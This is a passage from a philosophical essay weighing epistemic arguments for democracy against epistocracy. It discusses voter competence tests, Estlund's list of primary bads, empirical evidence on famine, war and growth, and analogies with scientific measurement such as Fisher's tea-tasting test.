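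Jason Brennan, the best-known defender of epistocracy, draws political conclusions from findings like these in *Against Democracy* (2016). Mulligan quotes him as saying there is "strong evidence that voters are in systematic error" and that their average reliability is below 0.5. If so, the jury theorem would count against democracy. But a survey about the causes of economic trouble cannot show how often voters choose the better candidate. Voters could be wrong about foreign aid and still choose the better candidate in six elections out of ten. To show that their reliability is below 0.5, Brennan would have to know which side should have won.

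Mulligan instead replies that a reliability below 0.5 would be just as useful as one above it, because a planner could choose whatever the voters rejected. But the planner would need to know whether their reliability was above or below 0.5 to decide whether to follow them.

### Who writes the examination?

Brennan has discussed an exam that citizens would have to pass to vote. The philosopher Julian Reiss objects that nobody could write a suitable one. Van Bouwel, in *Strengthening the epistemic case against epistocracy and for democracy*, divides Reiss's argument into two claims.

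Reiss first claims that knowing social science does not give anyone superior political judgement. An expert can give technical advice when she and her client agree on one clear goal, but politics involves many conflicting goals, and it is less clear how to achieve any of them. Reiss also claims that all social science is controversial. Researchers' opinions about the facts depend partly on their values, and they do not share standards of evidence. Brennan gives free trade as an example of something social scientists agree about. Reiss replies that this agreement exists, if at all, only among mainstream economists, and is very unlikely among historians of economics or economists of other schools.

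He does not deny that social science has facts, but he calls them fragile because they depend on the time and place, the time span considered, what a policy is compared with, and what is measured. Suppose the examination asks whether higher pay solves an army's recruitment problem. Higher pay may attract enough recruits this year but not in ten years, or enough recruits overall but too few engineers. Two citizens could give opposite answers and both be right about the question they had in mind.

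Cyril Hédoin, who defends epistocracy against this argument though not against moral objections, proposes asking voters only about claims that researchers hold with enough confidence. Van Bouwel replies that whether this works depends on how general the claims are. Reiss allows that a fully specified question may have a correct answer. An examiner could ask whether a particular pay rise increased enlistment in a particular country within two years. But the more precise the question, the less we can infer from its answer about the next pay rise.

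Adam Gibbons, in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*, grants all of Reiss's claims about social science but rejects his conclusion. He thinks Reiss overlooks "basic political facts", such as who the country's senators are, what the candidates propose, what the current law is and how the government spends its money. Experts do not disagree about these facts, and anyone can check them. A "minimal epistocracy" would give more power to citizens who know them. It might exclude people who failed a test, give extra votes to people who did well, or estimate how each part of the population would vote if it knew the facts.

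Some of these facts are trivia, and Gibbons concedes that it does not matter whether a voter can name the twenty-fourth president. But a voter who doesn't know which party passed a law may punish the wrong party, and a voter who is mistaken about a candidate's plans may elect someone whose policies she opposes. These are mistakes by the voter's own standards, so we can identify them without taking a side on what justice requires.

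Gibbons answers the objection he set out to answer by showing that some voters know more than others and that an examiner can identify them without relying on disputed social science. He explicitly leaves open whether they would make better decisions. Mulligan, though an epistocrat himself, doubts that anyone knows how to write a useful test. He wonders whether knowing how a bill becomes law improves a person's judgement of policy, and how to score someone with a doctorate in economics who can't find Iraq on a map. Examiners seem to face a trade-off, because the questions whose answers everyone accepts tend to be the least informative about what a country should do.

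Such a test would also change who votes. According to *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, women in the United States score lower than men on tests of political knowledge, and black and Hispanic people score lower than white people. These gaps partly reflect unequal access to good schools and to jobs in which people learn about politics. The article argues that citizens who owed their power to these gaps would have little incentive to close them. Even without malice, they could keep their advantage by leaving the schools as they are.

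### From facts to values

If these groups also have different values, a test of factual knowledge will change which values the voters bring to a decision. An epistocrat could welcome this if people who are right about the facts also tend to be right about values. Williams doubts that anyone may infer from people's knowledge of the facts that they are right about values. A simple model shows how much depends on whether the two are correlated.

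Suppose that whether conscription is right depends on one question of fact, whether there will be enough volunteers, and one question of value, what the state may demand of the young. To make the calculation easy, suppose also that a voter who gets exactly one of these wrong ends up on the wrong side, and that two mistakes cancel out. If *f* is her probability of being right about the fact and *v* her probability of being right about the value, and these are independent, then:

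P(right decision) = *fv* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *v*)

For a voter with *v* = 0.6, raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.9 improves her chance of deciding correctly from 0.52 to 0.58. For a voter with *v* = 0.4, the same gain in knowledge reduces it from 0.48 to 0.42, because she pursues the wrong aim more effectively. If *v* is 0.5, her knowledge of the facts makes no difference.

Political values are rarely this neatly opposed. Both camps in the conscription dispute would want an accurate estimate of how many people will volunteer, and each would decide better by its own standard with one. But the model shows why a high score on a factual test is not automatically a reason to give someone more power. We would also need to know whether her values tend to lead her to the right decision, which the test does not measure.

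People who do well on questions with agreed answers may also do well on disputed ones, since checking sources and listening to people they disagree with could help with both. Mulligan cites research in which more educated people were less racist. Almost everyone who isn't racist can accept this as some evidence that education improves moral judgement, because they already agree that racism is wrong. But it doesn't show whether educated people are more likely to be right about conscription, which people who reject racism disagree about.

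Van Bouwel describes a case in which greater expertise did not bring better judgement about aims. French scientists told parents of children with muscular dystrophy that little could be done because nobody yet understood the causes. The parents thought a lot could be done to make their children's lives longer and easier. They founded an association in which a board of parents directs the research and scientists advise the board. The scientists knew more about the disease, but living with it had taught the parents things about what the research should achieve.

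Brennan considers one possible solution, in which citizens vote on the goals of government and experts choose the means. Van Bouwel objects that a vote for a general goal, such as protecting the environment, leaves most of the difficult choices open, and that people often cannot separate goals from means. For example, a government might regard conscription as just one way of achieving security, but opponents of conscription object to the means itself. If citizens voted for security and experts then chose conscription, the experts would have decided whether conscription is morally acceptable.

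Another proposal, which Brennan calls government by simulated oracle, is meant to preserve citizens' values. The state would ask voters what they want, test what they know and record their age, race, income and so on. Statisticians would then estimate how the same population would have voted if it had been fully informed. This avoids giving power only to the people who pass the test. But the estimate relies on comparing informed and uninformed people with similar backgrounds, who may still differ in other ways. If people who follow politics closely also care more about military strength, the statisticians might conclude that better information makes voters favour conscription.

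### The same rule for both sides

Epistemic democrats can use all these difficulties against epistocracy, but most of the difficulties also apply to their own arguments. In 1993 Estlund pointed out that anyone who knew enough to say that the average voter was better than chance would very likely also know something about which voters were better than others. That person could then improve the majority's judgement by taking the vote away from the least competent. Someone can know an average without knowing the individual scores, as when a school publishes only its mean exam result, but calculating the average requires individual scores, and an epistocrat can ask to see them.

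Mulligan goes further, arguing that if democrats assume voters are independent and lean towards the truth, weighting votes by competence will do at least as well as counting them equally, and better if competence varies enough. Democrats who reply that all voters are equally competent are assuming what epistocrats deny. This is a strong argument against anyone who rests democracy on the jury theorem alone. Democrats can answer that nobody can estimate the weights safely, because real voters share newspapers, parties and prejudices. But these shared influences also undermine the assumption that voters are independent, which the theorem needs to show that majorities are reliable.

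The rule against assuming which decisions are right also applies to empirical evidence. Van Bouwel supports democracy partly with research on diverse teams in business and management. A firm usually knows what it wants from a team, so we may learn from this research how a varied group of citizens would perform when they share an aim. We can learn much less from it about how they would choose between aims. Economists' knowledge of trade has the same limitation when Brennan uses it to argue for epistocracy.

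Democrats and epistocrats could agree on a test of voters' competence for some questions. Before the conscription vote, for example, the government could ask the whole electorate, and separately the people who had passed Brennan's examination, how many volunteers a pay rise would attract. A year later everyone could see which group's median forecast had been closer. If one group's forecasts were repeatedly closer, both sides would have to admit that it was better at forecasting recruitment. Neither side has such a test for what a state may demand of an eighteen-year-old, so an epistocrat who says that ordinary voters are right about this only 40 per cent of the time has no better evidence than a democrat who says 60 per cent.

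## Can disasters that everyone wants to avoid serve as a neutral test?

Citizens who disagree about conscription can still agree that a state should not let people starve. Estlund bases a test of political systems on agreements of this kind. He lists six disasters, which he calls "primary bads": war, famine, economic collapse, political collapse, epidemic and genocide. A government that could have prevented one of these and did not has failed by almost anyone's standard. A defender of democracy can therefore use the number of famines as evidence without first taking a side on taxation or conscription.

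Estlund chose the six disasters by four criteria. Each must be serious enough that failing to prevent it would outweigh success on many smaller matters. They must also be varied enough that success in avoiding them is evidence about performance on matters not on the list. The list must be tractable, meaning short and simple enough for people to gather evidence on every item. Finally, it must be acceptable within public reason, that is, to every qualified point of view.

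The last criterion excludes some very important things from the list. If Christians are right, Estlund writes, the damnation of large numbers of souls might be among the worst things that could happen, but many reasonable people do not believe in damnation. He calls racial apartheid a disaster too, but leaves it off in the hope that a system's record on genocide will be informative enough. He counts only the "unfortunate examples" of war and collapse, because wars of self-defence and humanitarian intervention are sometimes justified and the collapse of a vicious regime may be better than its survival.

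He concedes that a system could avoid all six disasters and still perform terribly by the true standard of justice, if that standard includes important matters on which reasonable people disagree.

### From disasters to ordinary decisions

It would be absurd, Estlund says, to defend democracy merely by showing that it avoids disasters more often than a random procedure would. His argument is more ambitious:

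1. A proper democracy would do far better than chance at avoiding the primary bads.
2. These disasters are varied enough that success in avoiding them is evidence of success on other matters.
3. So a proper democracy probably does better than chance over the whole range of its decisions, if important decisions count for more.

The weighting in the conclusion can hide a poor record on ordinary decisions. Suppose disasters carry a fifth of the total weight, and a country handles them correctly 95 per cent of the time but gets only 45 per cent of its ordinary decisions right. Its weighted score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. That is better than a coin's 0.5, although a coin would do better on the ordinary decisions. This score would not reassure a citizen who has just lost a vote on income tax. To reassure her, Estlund needs the second step, from disasters to other matters.

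Estlund does not test democracies against the list, because he thinks that would take much more empirical research and institutional detail than a philosophical framework can supply. Gaus found some of Estlund's considerations suggestive but his overall case unconvincing. In *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011), Estlund agreed that he had offered little defence of the claim that democracies tend to decide well. He called such claims "provisional leaps", which a theorist adopts to see what theory they would support and must later find out whether they are true. He added that a claim's usefulness to a theory is no reason to believe it.

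It is also hard to tell whether a procedure avoids disasters better than chance would. Most countries have no famine in most years, and a government that chose its policies by lottery might usually avoid one too. No country has been governed this way, so researchers compare democracies with the dictatorships, monarchies and one-party states that have existed. If democracies have fewer disasters, that is a reason to prefer them to those regimes, but it does not directly show that they do better than random choice, or that equal votes do better than Mill's scheme of extra votes for the educated.

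### Famine

In the best-known claim of this kind, the economist Amartya Sen argued, notably in *Development as Freedom* (1999), that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argues that governments can usually prevent famine cheaply, for example by paying people to do public works so that they can buy food, and that elections and a free press give rulers a strong reason to do so. He mainly compares India with China. India's last great famine was in Bengal in 1943, under British rule. China's famine of 1958–61 killed perhaps 30 million people while the government continued the policies that had caused it, which no newspaper or opposition party could challenge.

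A comparison of two countries leaves many other explanations open. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess, 2002) compares 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. All of them had elections, but they differed in newspaper readership and in how closely parties competed. Where newspaper circulation was higher, state governments distributed more food after bad harvests and spent more on relief after floods. This supports Sen's explanation more directly than his own comparison does, although states with more newspaper readers may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

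*The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (Olivier Rubin, 2009) discusses two awkward cases for Sen's claim, the food crises in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, which both happened under elected governments. A defender of Sen can reply that the crises were too small to count as famines, or that these countries were not functioning democracies. Either reply may be right, but the second needs a definition of "functioning" that doesn't depend on whether people starved. Otherwise the claim is true by definition and cannot serve as evidence.

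Deaths from starvation are about as neutral a measure of political systems as there is. A libertarian and a follower of Rawls may disagree about whether the state should tax one person to feed another, but both would think worse of a political system if millions starved under it.

India's record also shows that success against one disaster may not extend to closely related problems. Its democracy prevented famine but did not do nearly as well against everyday malnutrition and disease. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China. India's was 12 per thousand people and China's was 7. For India's population of 781 million in 1986, this difference meant about 3.9 million additional deaths a year, so about every eight years India lost more people this way than China had lost in its famine.

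This fits Sen's explanation. A famine is sudden and visible, and the headlines can bring down a government, whereas chronic hunger is constant and rarely makes the news. If democracies avoid famine because governments fear scandal, we should expect them to do well where failure causes scandal, but we learn little about how well they handle other problems.

Estlund's view of voters suggests a more hopeful explanation. He points out that even the largest famines usually affect only a small part of a country's population, so purely self-interested voters would do little to prevent them. If the majority punishes a government for letting a minority starve, it must care about something besides itself, and that concern could improve other decisions. But this concern evidently did much less to help Indians who were dying slowly.

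### War

Political scientists have studied war more than any other item on the list. They usually check, for every pair of countries in every year, whether the two fought and whether both were democracies. Democracies have very rarely gone to war with each other. Critics suspect that something else explains this, such as wealth, trade or the alliances of the Cold War. Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that an overlooked cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the pattern away. By the same kind of calculation, they report, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

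This finding is impressive, but it covers only how democracies treat each other. Whether they fight fewer wars overall is much more disputed, since they have often fought non-democracies. A democracy surrounded by dictatorships could fight many wars even if the finding is correct.

The measure is also less neutral than it looks. Researchers commonly count a conflict as a war if at least 1,000 people die in battle, a rule that people can apply whatever their view of justice. But Estlund wants to count only unjustified wars, and people who agree that these should be avoided can still disagree about which wars are unjustified. Suppose the country with the threatening neighbour surrenders without a fight. Researchers record no war, and a pacifist may call this a success, while others think the government betrayed its people. If the country fights and 50,000 people die, researchers record a war,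 but those who think the defence was just do not count it as a primary bad.

### Growth

Estlund's list includes economic collapse but not economic growth, on which economists have better data. Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after their economies have shrunk, so growth after the change could be an ordinary recovery rather than an effect of democracy. They therefore allowed for each country's previous income. Because democracy tends to spread in regional waves, they also used changes in neighbouring countries to help predict when a country would become democratic. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent after 25 years, or roughly 0.7 per cent a year. Markus Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth,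 Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let the effect differ from country to country and found a smaller but still positive average effect.

Nearly everyone would rather their country were richer if nothing else changed, but growth usually changes other things too, and people disagree about how much it is worth. A follower of Rawls wants to know what happened to the poorest, whose incomes can fall while the average rises. An environmentalist may think some of the growth did more harm than good. So income is a neutral measure of one thing most people value, but using it to measure justice requires a disputed premise about how much income matters.

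### Did voters choose the better president for the economy?

These studies compare whole systems of government, so their results might be due more to courts, newspapers or civil servants than to voters. This need not be a problem for Estlund, who counts the decisions of appointed officials among a democracy's decisions. But assessing voters' competence requires studying votes.

Berger and Sales (2020), in *Testing Epistemic Democracy's Claims for Majority Rule*, look for a goal that voters share in an election about many issues. They imagine two voters in the 2012 American presidential election. Alice opposes abortion and leans towards Mitt Romney, while Bernice is pro-choice and leans towards Barack Obama, but both want more Americans to have health insurance. If each is more likely to believe that a candidate would insure more people when this is true, the candidate who would do so gains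 an advantage, whatever the two women think about abortion.

This argument requires less of voters than Condorcet's theorem does. They need not be right more than half the time, as long as they are more likely to believe a claim when it is true than when it is false. Its conclusion is also weaker, because voters care about other things besides the shared goal. Being better on that goal raises a candidate's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Like Condorcet, Berger and Sales assume that votes are independent, though they acknowledge that real votes are not.

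The test used economic growth, measured by the yearly change in average income after tax. The data were 21,944 responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, from the elections of 1956 to 2016. After allowing for the respondent's party, race, state and personal finances, an extra percentage point of growth raised the odds of voting for the president's party by about 20 per cent (margin of error 10 to 32).

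Berger and Sales then added respondents' beliefs about how the economy had done over the past year, which the survey has recorded since 1980. The effect of actual growth fell almost to zero. They conclude that growth affects votes by changing what people believe about the economy, and that these beliefs are fairly accurate. They also divided respondents by race, age, class, education and other characteristics, and found no group that tended to think the economy was growing when it was shrinking. So, at least on this question, they found no sign of the prejudice that could make voters less accurate than a coin flip.

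To see how much these beliefs mattered, they replaced each year's beliefs with the average for all years, as if voters had not noticed whether times were good or bad. This changed the winner of the popular vote in five of the ten elections from 1980 to 2016 (1980, 1992, 2000, 2008 and 2016). Another version of the calculation changed the winner in all ten, and elsewhere in the article they put the number between three and eight. The effect seems large, but its exact size is uncertain.

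Even so, the study shows only that voters rewarded the president's party after good years and punished it after bad ones, not that they chose the candidate who would bring more growth. The correlation with actual growth was 0.67 for respondents' views of the past year but only 0.16 for their expectations about the coming year. When Berger and Sales controlled for expectations but not for beliefs about the past, actual growth kept most of its effect on votes. They point out that a good year tends to follow a good year. But if growth would have continued under either party, voters gained nothing by keeping the one in office. And in 2000 and 2016, the candidate who won the popular vote did not become president.

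Williams grants, for the sake of argument, that voters usually pick the candidate who is better for growth, but he objects that this may not be the right candidate. In some elections other matters are more important than growth, and a competent voter would put them first. Suppose one candidate would raise incomes by an extra one per cent but also start an unjust war. A voter who chose her for the economy would be voting badly, even though he had judged growth correctly.

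He adds that the better candidate for growth may be the right choice for some other reason, so that people who vote on the economy choose rightly by luck. This second point weakens a claim about reliability less, because reliability depends only on how often voters are right. It matters more for predicting how they will do next time, when growth and the other reason may favor different candidates.

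Berger and Sales's evidence is similar to a test of who can forecast army recruitment. It shows that voters' beliefs respond to the truth when nearly everyone shares the goal and people can observe the relevant fact in their own neighbourhoods. This is evidence against the view that voters know nothing, but it leaves open how well they judge questions on which their goals conflict. Berger and Sales do not claim to have settled what matters most in an election.

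### Which disasters count?

According to Williams, people disagree even about which kinds of event belong on the list of six primary bads. One person may think that epidemics are not morally comparable to genocide, and another that suicides and drug overdoses belong on the list if enough people die of them. They also disagree about particular events. Someone who counts the world wars may not count the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which killed far fewer people, while someone else may count those too because she thinks neither was justified. Good democracies would fail the test if the list were so long that it included lesser evils they had not prevented, and bad ones would pass if it were too short.

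Scoring democracy by both a long list and a short one only starts the regress of ever more standards, but some comparisons escape it. Suppose we compare a democracy with a rival system over fifty years and count events of three kinds:

| Kind of event | Democracy | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Famine | 0 | 1 |
| Unjustified war | 2 | 2 |
| Epidemic of overdoses | 3 | 1 |

On a list of famines and wars, the democracy has 2 disasters and its rival has 3. If we add epidemics of overdoses, the democracy has 5 and its rival has 4, so the result depends on whether we count overdoses. But if the democracy had suffered only one epidemic of overdoses, it would have done at least as well as its rival on every kind of event. No choice of list or weights could then put the rival ahead, so citizens could agree on the comparison without first agreeing on a list.

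So the regress is a serious problem only where the records are mixed. They often are, as India's and China's were on famine and ordinary mortality. The method also requires agreement on how many disasters of each kind occurred, which would be hard to reach for unjustified wars. Still, Williams goes too far when he suggests that any chosen standard is probably too disputed to use. If one system regularly starved its people and another never did, few citizens would need everyone to agree on whether the war in Afghanistan was justified before drawing a conclusion.

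A defender of democracy can also make the test too easy by choosing which democracies to count. Hall (2024), in *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority*, says the Covid-19 epidemic seems to show that real democracies are not good at avoiding even the primary bads. He adds that American democracy may not be the kind Estlund recommends, because Estlund never specifies which arrangements would do well. Unless Estlund describes a proper democracy in advance, he can dismiss any democracy that fails as not a proper one. Sen's word "functioning" raises the same difficulty.

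### Careful only when disaster threatens

The most damaging objection is that a procedure that avoids disasters may not make ordinary decisions well. Williams compares inferring one from the other to trusting a thermometer at every temperature because it is right at the boiling point of water. Perhaps most people pay little attention to politics until war or famine threatens and they have much to lose. If so, democracies could reliably avoid disasters and still decide badly about schools, pensions and prisons.

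Hall traces the problem to a conflict between two of Estlund's criteria, variety and weight. The primary bads appear varied because they concern health, the economy and foreign relations. But the weight criterion ensures that they are all extreme, and people with different moral views agree most easily about extreme events. Utilitarians and believers in individual rights both want to prevent epidemics, but they disagree with each other, and among themselves, about whether the state should provide health care for everyone. Hall concludes that a procedure's success with epidemics implies nothing about how well it decides health policy.

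He also argues that Estlund shows only that democracies would correctly decide *whether* to avoid an epidemic, which nobody disputes. Citizens do disagree about how to avoid one. But this objection overlooks that a country passes the test by keeping deaths low, which requires finding measures that work. If democracies did prevent epidemics better than other systems, they would have shown some skill at choosing means as well as ends.

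"Implies nothing" is also too strong if it means that a good record is no evidence of general competence. Suppose an observer considers three possibilities equally likely: voters are good at politics in general, they are good only when disaster threatens, or they are no better than chance at anything. In the first two cases, the country escapes each serious danger with probability 0.95, and in the third with probability 0.5. If the country faces ten such dangers and escapes them all, the observer can practically rule out the third possibility, and her confidence that voters are good in general rises from one third to almost one half.

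But it can never rise above one half, however many disasters the country avoids. The first two possibilities predict the same record, so the record cannot help her choose between them. She needs evidence about how the country handles lesser matters or about why it avoids disasters. Estlund seems to see this, since he says we would have to show that democracies avoid the primary bads "and why". If they avoid them because citizens discuss problems well and care about one another, they should also do well on other decisions. If they avoid them because governments fear losing office after a visible catastrophe, their success may not extend far. The evidence on famine fits the second explanation better.

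### What would avoiding disasters justify?

Someone might give up the second step and defend democracy only on the ground that it prevents disasters. People with very different views of justice could accept this defence, and it would give them a strong reason to prefer elected governments to dictatorships that let millions starve. Williams thinks it concedes too much. He asks why we should not prefer epistocracy if democracy were right about disasters and wrong about everything else. The answer depends partly on whether an epistocracy would avoid disasters equally well, and on whether anyone could show that it decides other matters better. On questions of value, epistocrats have no more of an agreed measure than democrats do. This blocks the argument for epistocracy but does not show that democracy decides those questions well.

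The evidence about disasters also does not clearly favour equal votes. Sen's explanation depends on competitive elections and a free press, and a country that gave graduates two votes could have both. Denying some people the vote altogether may be more dangerous than giving others extra votes. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, when the British government answered to an elected parliament but few Irish people could vote. A single case cannot show that wider suffrage would have saved them, but it is a reason to worry about any epistocracy that took the vote away from the people most likely to go hungry.

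A country could also hold elections so that voters can remove a government that allows a famine, and draw lots to settle ordinary questions such as the rate of income tax. If the case for democracy rested only on preventing disasters, it would give no reason to object to drawing lots. The eighteen-year-old who voted against conscription would, if he accepted everything Sen says about famine, have a good reason not to help overthrow the elected government, but still no reason to think the vote on conscription was more likely to be right than a coin toss.

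## Does the comparison with scientific method hold?

Astronomers cannot directly measure the temperature at the centre of the sun, but they believe their estimate because they trust the methods that produced it. Estlund thinks epistemic democrats can trust voting in much the same way. He points out that scientists often cannot check a method's results against the truth, so they have to argue that the method tends to find the truth, whatever it is. If this kind of formal argument is acceptable in science, he thinks it should be acceptable in political philosophy too.

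One might object that scientists check experiments against other experiments. A chemist who doubts a new test for lead in drinking water can send the same samples to a laboratory that uses an older test. If the two agree, she trusts the new test because it gave answers she already had, so her argument is substantive. Estlund replies by asking why she trusts the older test. If she checked it against a still older one, the same question arises, and she cannot keep checking for ever. At some point she relies on a method for a reason other than having compared its results with the truth.

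Estlund's other reply concerns prediction. When a theory's predictions come true, scientists count this as evidence for its other claims, including some that nobody can check. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated from irregularities in Uranus's orbit that an unknown planet must be pulling on it, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of where he had predicted. The discovery was a reason to trust Newton's theory of gravity where nobody had tested it. Estlund thinks the inference from avoiding disasters to deciding well in general has the same form, and he calls the formal method "familiar and above reproach".

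Both replies are sound but incomplete. The regress shows that everyone has to trust some method without checking it against the truth, but it does not show that voting is such a method. The chemist's checks usually end with an observation, such as the colour of a liquid or the position of a needle, that her critics trust as much as she does. Checks on a vote about conscription end with convictions about what a state may demand of the young, which the two camps dispute.

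Le Verrier's later work shows that the argument about prediction also needs a way to detect mistakes. In 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. His success with Neptune was a good reason to look for Vulcan, but it did not exist. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the irregularity without it. If a country that prevents famines adopts an unjust income tax, no similar observation can reveal the mistake.

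Finding Neptune is also more closely connected to Newton's theory than preventing famine is to taxation. Le Verrier used Newton's law to calculate where Neptune was, so if the law had been badly wrong, Neptune would probably not have been where he predicted. A government doesn't use its views on income tax to prevent a famine, so preventing one doesn't test those views.

### What a research design takes for granted

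Ingham made the comparison with a single research design, whose justification does not presuppose the hypothesis under test. A very simple design makes it easier to see what such a justification does presuppose. The best-known example is a test that the statistician R. A. Fisher first published in 1935, according to *Milk, Tea, and Statistics*.

Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, describes a test of a lady's claim that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into her cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in an order determined by cards or dice. The lady, who knows there are four of each, has to sort them into the two groups. She can pick four cups one after another in 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways. Each set of four can be picked in 24 different orders, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 possible sets, and only one contains the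 four cups that had milk first. Someone without the skill will therefore get a perfect score about once in 70 attempts.

Sixteen of the other sets contain three of the right cups and one wrong one. A person who guesses has a 17 in 70 chance, or about 24 per cent, of getting at least three right, which is too high for three right to be convincing. Fisher decides before the test begins that only a perfect score will count in the lady's favour.

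People who believe the lady and people who don't can both accept all of this before she drinks anything. They can also agree on how much a perfect score should change their minds. Suppose that if the lady has the skill, she never makes a mistake. A perfect score is then 70 times as likely if she has the skill as if she lacks it, so it multiplies the odds in her favour by 70 (though Fisher himself did not reason in terms of odds). A sceptic who started at 1,000 to 1 against will still doubt her, at about 14 to 1 against, but cannot complain that the test was rigged.

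The design is neutral about the lady's skill, but it relies on a lot of other knowledge. The experimenter knows which cups had milk first because she poured them. She also has to be sure that nothing else gives the answer away. Fisher imagines that all the cups with milk first also contain sugar and the others do not. Anyone can then sort the cups into the right two groups and only has to guess which group is which. A person without the skill now gets a perfect score half the time instead of once in 70, so the factor of 70 falls to 2.

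Fisher says the experimenter cannot make the cups alike in every other respect, because the thickness of the cups, the strength of the tea and countless other things will always vary a little. His safeguard is to let chance decide which cups get the milk first, which protects the test even against influences nobody has thought of. Suppose the lady unconsciously likes thin china and would pick the four thinnest cups whatever was in them. If dice decide which cups get the milk first, there is only a 1 in 70 chance that the four thinnest are the right four.

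In the political case, the hypothesis is that conscription is right, and the result is that a majority votes for it. To judge how strongly this result supports the hypothesis, we would need to know how likely voters are to approve conscription if it is wrong, just as Fisher knows how likely a perfect score is if the lady has no skill.

Some electoral rules remove a known source of bias, much as an experimenter keeps sugar out of the cups. A secret ballot prevents employers from punishing workers for their votes, and some American states vary the order of names on the ballot because the candidate at the top tends to gain a few votes. Both camps can support such rules without agreeing about conscription, which is a success for the formal approach. But the rules deal only with influences that somebody has noticed. Fisher could guard against the rest by using dice to decide which cups got milk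 first, whereas the justice of conscription can't be assigned at random. A country could stop any faction from packing the electorate by choosing its voters by lot, but those voters would still hold any prejudice shared by the whole population.

Fisher adds that a larger experiment can detect a weaker skill. With twelve cups, six of each kind, the lady can mistake one cup of each kind and still get a score that a guesser would reach only 4 per cent of the time. Epistemic democrats often claim only that voting is slightly better than chance, which would take a very large experiment to confirm. A procedure that was right 51 per cent of the time would have to settle nearly 7,000 yes-or-no questions with known answers to have an even chance of passing Fisher's usual standard, a score that guessing would reach less than one time in twenty. At ten national referendums a year, roughly the Swiss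 rate, this would take almost seven centuries.

### Thermometers without an answer key

The tea test has an answer key, but scientists have sometimes had to manage without one. In 1693, as NYU's *Inventing Temperature* reports, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that makers of thermometers each kept their own standards, so nobody could tell what the degrees on another maker's instrument meant. The obvious remedy was to mark the level of the liquid in freezing water and again in boiling water, and to divide the distance between the marks into 100 equal parts. But thermometers made in this way disagree if they contain different liquids. NYU lecture notes give these readings, from a history of temperature by the philosopher of science Hasok Chang:

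| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 25, the water thermometer reads 5. The better instrument is the one whose liquid expands evenly as the temperature rises. But to find out whether mercury expands evenly, we have to know the temperature at each stage, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. The philosopher Julian Reiss describes the same circle for measurement in general. We can't check a procedure without knowing the value it is supposed to measure, which we can learn only from a procedure we have already checked.

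Williams argues that assessing a real democracy involves the same kind of circle, with the vote in place of the thermometer and the right decision in place of the temperature. He calls Estlund's comparison with science a double-edged sword, since a political philosopher who borrows the methods of science also takes on its problems. He does not think the circle threatens all of social science, since researchers can often trust the inputs to a model because others have already tested similar ones. The circle becomes a problem where people deeply disagree about which results are correct, and it is then as much a problem for epistocrats as for democrats.

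Reiss, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, considers three ways out of the circle: scientists can settle the matter by definition, rely on fixed points, or adjust instruments and judgements to each other. Williams finds a political counterpart for each.

### Settling it by definition

Chemists have repeatedly replaced thermometers with ones they considered more accurate. This would make no sense if they had defined temperature as whatever the old instrument showed, such as a mercury thermometer, because that instrument could then never be wrong.

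Defining a unit also does not settle how to measure it. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac 2019) gives the example of the second, which scientists define as 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero. Nobody can cool an atom to absolute zero, so the people who run atomic clocks use theory to correct for the difference. The definition fixes what "second" means but does not guarantee that any clock is right.

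The closest political counterpart is the view that the right decision is whatever the majority chooses. This view implies that a majority can never treat anyone unjustly, which is hard to believe. Williams also mentions the puzzle of a referendum and an election with conflicting results on the same question. If voters reject conscription in a June referendum and elect a parliament pledged to introduce it in September, the view implies that conscription is both wrong and right.

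Epistemic democrats reject this view, but Williams groups their formal arguments with it because both start from confidence in the procedure. The grouping is a little unfair, since a formal argument allows that the majority may be wrong. His main, stronger objection is that formal arguments show only that the majority is probably right *if* voters are competent, sincere and independent. Similarly, a thermometer is accurate if its tube has an even bore and its liquid is pure, but knowing this does not tell a chemist whether her own thermometer is accurate.

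Williams illustrates the gap with a case from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers on certain conditions and improved their children's welfare. It worked largely because Mexico had clinics that could monitor what the children ate. Thirty countries copied the programme, whether or not they had such clinics, and many of the copies failed. Voting might likewise work well in one place and badly in another because of some condition that nobody thought to list.

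Williams emphasises the danger of what he calls Trojan horses, which are selfish proposals that their backers present as demands of justice. For example, arms manufacturers might campaign for conscription by arguing that rich and poor should share the burden of defence. If voters are only slightly more likely than chance to choose correctly, misleading a few of them is enough to make the majority less reliable than a coin toss.

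Goodin and Spiekermann suggest that campaign lies may have led voters to the wrong result in the 2016 Brexit referendum. Williams accepts that if most experts consider a campaign's claims misleading, and polls show that many voters believed them, we have a reason to doubt that the vote was reliable. But he denies that this settles the matter, because the lies may have changed too few votes to affect the result, or may have pushed mistaken voters to the correct side. That is true, but Williams has still conceded something to the formal approach. We can see that a fault in a referendum makes its result less trustworthy without knowing whether Britain should have left the European Union.

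### Relying on fixed points

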